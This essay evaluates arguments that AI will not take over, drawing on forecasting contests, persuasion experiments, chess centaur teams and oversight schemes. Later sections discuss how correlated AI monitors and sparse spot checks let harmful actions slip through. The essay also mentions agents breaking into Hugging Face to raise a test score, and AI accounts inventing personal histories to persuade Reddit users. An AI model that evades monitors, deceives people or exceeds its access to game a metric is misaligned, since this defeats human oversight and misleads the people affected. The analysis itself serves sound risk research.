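The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that unpredictability does erase a better planner's advantage. They expect AI to surpass humans in engineering, hacking and much of science, where people can judge a piece of work on its own merits soon after it is finished. Running a company or a country is different, because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until it has played out over years.

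They argue that forecasting errors rise with the time horizon until they level off at the error of some simple rule of thumb. A sophisticated forecaster beats the rule by a wide margin at short horizons but does no better past a certain point. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to skip "clocklike" questions, which simple rules answer well, and "cloud-like" ones, which no one can answer well, and to work on those in between. They conclude that an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive, whose advantage over a human one would be "much more muted, if any."

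They add that an AI's long-range strategy might resemble a queen sacrifice in chess, which only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify. A company's board would have to follow such a plan blindly for years, which they doubt any sensible board would do.

The claim about horizons is sound for any truly chaotic system. But Barak and Edelman say they don't mean "chaotic" in its full formal sense, and they don't estimate how quickly errors grow in business or politics. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether the useful horizon for a company is three months or ten years.

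A planner that can't predict far ahead can still gain a large long-term advantage. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one can forecast only a month ahead but uses those forecasts to grow 1% a month faster than the other. After ten years, it will be about 3.3 times as large as its rival.

### What Swedish test scores can show

Barak and Edelman support their view with data on Swedish men from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, including scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Barak and Edelman regard the politicians and chief executives in the data as making the long-range decisions.

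| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
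| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513,000 |

Leaders earn more than the professionals but score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

Leaders may have modest intelligence scores because leadership also requires other traits. Suppose success as a leader depends equally on intelligence and four unrelated traits, such as ambition and charm, and that companies pick the top 0.1% of people on the total. Those leaders would average only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though more intelligence would make any of them a better leader. Heads of large companies actually average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which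 is what we would expect with the same cutoff if intelligence had a correlation of about 0.25 with suitability for the job. So the table is decent evidence that intelligence is one of many traits that matter in human leadership, but not that a leader would gain nothing from being much more intelligent.

Selection also affects the other rows. Medical schools admit students largely on their grades, so doctors would score high whether or not their daily work required it. Among chief executives, who do roughly similar jobs, the average score rises with company size, which goes against Barak and Edelman's interpretation. A reader of the essay also questioned the division into short and long horizons, since some mathematicians pursue a programme for decades while many executives think about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

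The largest gap in the table is 0.8 standard deviations. We can't infer the effect of a much larger gap from differences that small among people with the same kind of brain.

### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments provide a more direct test. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that many tasks have high "irreducible error", caused by randomness in the events themselves, and that humans are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

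The website Metaculus runs regular contests between AI forecasting programs and professional forecasters. Both sides give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. The spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest results, from December 1. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935).

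| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer contest, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

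Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with "superforecasters" (people with a record of exceptional accuracy). It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

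That comparison is weaker than the Metaculus one. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so their scores have to be statistically adjusted to compare them with AI scores on current questions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters complain that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgment does. They also object that new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human mark by luck.

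Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median and the best AI system came closest. We would expect no one to beat the price if it were already near the limit of what anyone can know, but correcting for 527 tests would also hide a small real advantage.

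The forecasting half of the prediction has held up so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, described some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be, which was premature for forecasting. But AI would roughly match humans for a while whether it was about to overtake them or about to stop at the same limit. The bots went from a clear defeat to a near tie in about a year, and the change since spring is too small to show whether they are still improving. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats the prediction as a good test of whether the human level is special, and expects a decisive answer by July 2028.

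Equally accurate forecasters can still differ in usefulness. Astral Codex Ten bought an AI forecast with 212 sources that took five minutes and cost $8, whereas human superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a professional forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his program had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. He did not expect to repeat this, because the program had used up most of the easy bets. A forecaster with a slight edge over the market can profit by making many bets, as the Medallion fund did.

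These contests mostly concern events a few months away, so they don't settle what happens over the years that Barak and Edelman have in mind.

### Persuasion

Heninger and Johnson suggest that if human behaviour is partly chaotic, a superintelligence will find people harder to manipulate. Barak and Edelman are also skeptical about manipulation, remarking that intelligence is of limited use in getting a dog to give up a bone.

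*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people and expert persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

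| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching did not make debaters significantly more persuasive, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

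The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The AI therefore didn't need to predict its listeners' thinking unusually well, and any chaos in that thinking did little to protect them.

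AI also did better when being persuaded cost people money. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group's, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), asked people to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was mainly among people who already supported the cause.

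These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because signing a petition or giving away a few pence hardly goes against a person's interests. They had already made this objection to an experiment where people could give a £20 bonus to charity. But the results do count against their reason for the prediction. If humans were close to the limit of persuasion in general, an AI could not have shifted opinions so much further than champion debaters did.

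Success in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary life, where nobody pays people to read an AI's messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that it hasn't, because AI can win a debate but can't make people listen. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, estimates that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. Linch also describes an exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users, partly by inventing personal histories.

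### Preparing, correcting and steering

One reader of Heninger and Johnson's post replied that people deal with the weather mainly by preparing for whatever comes. Suppose an outdoor concert earns $100,000 on a dry day and loses $60,000 on a wet one. With a 30% chance of rain, it earns $52,000 on average. A perfect forecast would let the organiser cancel on wet days, which raises the average to $70,000. A $15,000 tent that keeps everyone dry guarantees $85,000, which is more than the average with a perfect forecast.

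Preparations for unpredictable events mostly favour whoever can afford them, which at present means people. Greater intelligence helps when the necessary equipment, such as a tent, isn't for sale and has to be invented.

An agent can also correct errors before they grow. Nobody can predict far ahead which way an upright stick will fall, but most people can learn to balance a metre-long one on a fingertip. Its tilt doubles about every 0.18 seconds, so a small error roughly doubles during a human reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the person can still correct it. The tilt of a ten-centimetre pencil doubles every 0.06 seconds, so an error grows about elevenfold in the same 0.2 seconds. That is too much for a person to correct, but a machine that reacts fast enough can still balance the pencil.

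Quick correction therefore favours the faster side, which may not be the more intelligent one. Another reader observed that an opponent with quick feedback can cancel the effects of a much cleverer agent's interventions. Narayanan and Kapoor note that where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep overall control. Speed helps little when results come slowly. If a company learns only after eight years whether it should have built a factory, it can't correct the decision in time, and the advantage goes to whoever recognises early signs of failure.

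Instability can make a system easier to steer. If disturbances double every two days, a small push has about a thousand times its original effect after 20 days. NASA engineers used this kind of sensitivity to redirect ISEE-3, a spacecraft that had been studying the solar wind and wasn't built to visit a comet. With small, well-timed engine firings and five passes by the Moon, they sent it through a comet's tail in 1985.

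Steering like this strongly favours the more intelligent side, but only under demanding conditions. The planner has to understand how the system behaves and know its current state with an error smaller than the push, because that error grows as fast as the push's effect. The engineers could track ISEE-3 continuously, and they had no opponent. A human rival can push back, or make some decisions at random, which even a perfect model of their reasoning would not predict.

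The planner also has to stay in contact, because a chaotic system drifts off its intended path once the corrections stop. Opinions seem to behave somewhat similarly. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4, leaving AI only 1.5 points ahead. An AI that wanted lasting influence would have to keep talking to people. They could refuse, but many may not want to, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

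## Are humans with AI tools the real opponent?

The relative-advantage reply compares AI with humans, but some skeptics object that an AI trying to take power would face people who have AI systems of their own. Whatever makes AI stronger might then make its opponents stronger too.

### Short-term tools against a long-term planner

Barak and Edelman also apply their distinction between short-term work and long-term strategy to AI systems. A short-term system might design a bridge, while a long-term system pursues a strategy over years. They accept that both kinds may exist and ask whether a long-term system could beat humans who use short-term ones. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI.

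If short-term systems are nearly as useful as long-term ones, people can have most of AI's benefits without handing over strategy. Barak and Edelman think engineers may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system without its goals. They also point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover, with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. Checking works better for bridge designs than for strategies whose results take years to appear.

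The all-AI firm can use short-term tools too, so the tools give neither side much advantage and the result depends on who directs them better. The argument therefore still relies on the claim that unpredictability prevents a better strategist from gaining much.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. They focus on power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same biology as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools, and AI is another tool. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that progress in AI can improve people's abilities as well as AI's. For example, research done with AI might lead to better training for human forecasters.

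The claim that people with AI can match an AI is hard to test, because they can always do so by letting it do the task. The claim is substantial only if the people contribute to the result or keep control of what the AI does. The persuasion experiments don't settle this, since the debaters who lost to AI wrote their own messages.

### Institutions instead of individuals

Barak and Edelman also argue that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck on human achievement since the development of language. Newton was not necessarily more intelligent than Archimedes, but he lived later and had more of other people's work to build on. They compare this to universality in computing. Once a simple machine passes a certain threshold, it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so its limits come from total resources rather than the complexity of its parts. If language took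 humans past a similar threshold, an AI has to compete with companies, governments and whole scientific fields.

Comparing an AI with one person understates what humanity can do, but a large group doesn't always outperform a brilliant individual. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a 62-move game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. They had a day per move, advice from strong young players and the help of chess programs.

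Universality also concerns what a system can eventually compute, not how quickly. If total resources decide the outcome, AI can add to its own by running more copies. Language models also learn from the written record of earlier generations, which is the advantage Newton had over Archimedes.

The Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI compares AI with institutions from the start, defining a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues give the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The AI would have to do better than them in about a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 person-years of work in about one year.

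Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to 2010 technology because what people can do changes as their tools improve. Without that limit, the experts could first build a superintelligence and then let it do the task. They also consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which an AI working alone does about as well as the same AI working with a large group of people. Such a system would directly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim.

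Defining such a system doesn't show that anyone can build it. The report does, however, list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power:

- it takes in and produces information quickly, so that current models can read several books in seconds;
- it can think faster, or pursue more lines of thought at once;
- it can have a far larger working memory and memorise far more;
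- it can move from one computer to another;
- developers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned;
- its copies can share experience directly, without having to put it into words.

People with AI tools get some of these benefits too, since a company can run a thousand copies of a model. Genewein and colleagues agree that faster computers help people, but expect AI to benefit disproportionately. A person's reading speed and memory stay the same, so a team gains less if every decision has to go through a person. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that speed is irrelevant to most tasks. Chess is an exception, they think, because a person can hardly do better than accept the computer's move.

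### Human–computer teams in chess

Chess players have tried combining humans and computers for longer than almost anyone else. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult an engine. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The engines had removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the first winners were two American amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, who used three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster working with another strong player and computers of his own. Their skill was in using the engines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, reports more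 generally that as engines improved, a person's own chess ability predicted results less well, and the ability to choose, configure and tune engines became more important.

Human–computer teams won nearly all of these tournaments, although an entry based on the supercomputer Hydra won the second. The teams' moves were not clearly better than those of engines playing alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines from the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'.

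The advantage of human–computer teams did not last. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that a human–computer team called Intagrand won a two-month event with 30 entrants. But in a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best human–computer team came third. Barak and Edelman know of no major event of this kind since the release of AlphaZero, presumably because the human members would be superfluous.

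Correspondence chess shows what happened next, because its rules allow engines and give players days to think about each move. Hans Berliner won the world championship of 1965–68 with 12 more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 2020–22 championship with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins resulted from a clerical error. As recently as 2017, he had won with an opening idea that engines missed unless they searched deeply. Strong events now sometimes end without a win, and ten players shared the world title after his.

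In chess, a person with a good engine rarely loses to anyone, even though the person adds almost nothing. This supports the skeptics, though perhaps not in the way they hoped. People don't have to improve on their tools if the tools are as good as the opponent's and a draw is enough. But they have to let the tool make the decisions, so they no longer check its judgment.

### Knowing whom to trust

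*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) uses simulated chess teams to study how a team can tell which member has the better move. The members were Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1900, and a version of the engine Leela of similar strength. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The table shows the share of points each team won in its 1,000 games against Stockfish.

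| Who played or chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong engine | up to 0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate how everyone would play | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but it was a worse manager than the trained network, which started with no knowledge of the rules of chess and did not see the suggested moves. The network learned some chess during training, and it learned which member to choose in which positions. The engine probably did not account for its weaker teammates' later mistakes.

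When Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with a somewhat stronger version, both managers still improved on Leela alone, but neither did with much stronger versions. The oracle still found large gains, so even a much weaker partner sometimes had the better move, but the managers could not identify those cases without the oracle's foresight.

People face the same difficulty in other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. Hedges' g expresses each difference as a multiple of the typical spread in scores. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Teams beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better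 (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. As AI improves, that judgment has to become much more reliable to be useful. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right on 27% of questions, and only the person is right on 7%. To do better than the AI alone, the person must be almost four times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person must be more than 42 times as likely.

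If the person and the AI tend to miss the same questions, the person has even less to add. The mathematical limits on team performance in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) depend on this overlap and on how well each member's confidence matches their accuracy. In practice, some people accept the AI's suggestions without thinking, while *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites evidence that people give too little weight to correct AI advice.

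Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results included a test of AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably includes little evidence on the newest models.

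Some teams of a person and an AI outperform either one alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a standard ordering algorithm. When a language model reviewed that advice before the person decided, the average score was 0.534. That was about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the person and the model when each worked separately with the same algorithm.

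These results only partly support the skeptics. People judging hotel reviews with AI tools closed most of the gap between unaided people's accuracy and the AI's. But they were still four percentage points less accurate than the AI, which could decide a contest that repeats often enough. They could remove this deficit by always accepting the AI's answer, but only if they trust the AI.

### What the tools have to be like

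The skeptics' argument requires tools that work reliably. Gray Swan measured widely different cheating rates, which suggests that reliability depends heavily on the model. People who can't rely on a tool have to check its work, so they lose much of the speed they wanted it for.

Defenders also need the tools before an attack. AI companies usually test their strongest models internally before releasing them, so if one of those models were the threat, everyone outside the company would have to respond with weaker ones. Early access can also help defenders. For example, when unreleased models found cryptographic weaknesses, their developers withheld the details. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to write software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would protect against human attackers too.

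Finally, the tools must not share the goals of the system they are meant to stop. If three AI monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their failures are independent, only one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. If the monitors are copies of one model, with the same blind spot or the same goal that leads them to ignore harmful actions, one in ten gets past. Using a different company's model may help, but models trained on similar data can still have similar weaknesses.

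Barak and Edelman answer that a truly short-term system has no long-term goals to share. They expect a system trained on short tasks to pursue exactly those tasks, though they concede in a footnote that such training might produce long-term goals by accident. Even if it doesn't, a system with only short-term goals can cause serious harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to get a better test score.

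### Speed and authority

Even with good tools, people can slow a team down. Suppose an AI agent chooses an action in five seconds and a person takes two minutes to check it. If the person checks every action, the team takes 25 times as long as the agent alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that requiring human approval for everything usually fails, because either the person starts approving actions without really checking them or a less careful competitor wins.

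They recommend lighter forms of control, such as audits, automatic shut-offs, and permissions that give a system only the access it needs. If the person in the example checks a random 1% of actions, the team is only about 24% slower than the agent alone. The person then has a 63% chance of checking at least one action in a harmful plan that takes 100 actions, but only a 1% chance of checking a single harmful action. Spot checks therefore work much better against plans that take many actions than against those that take one or a few, and only if the person recognises the harm.

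The skeptics' best answer is that people don't have to outthink an AI to control it. A company's board can dismiss a chief executive who understands the business far better than any director does. Similarly, people own the computers, hold the legal authority and can cut off an AI's access to money or networks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its design. This is a good reason to doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings power.

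But authority only helps if people use it, and competition may discourage them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to punish companies that control AI poorly, and cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Those failures were easy to see. An AI that makes profitable decisions while gradually gaining influence would give customers and regulators much less reason to step in. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't.
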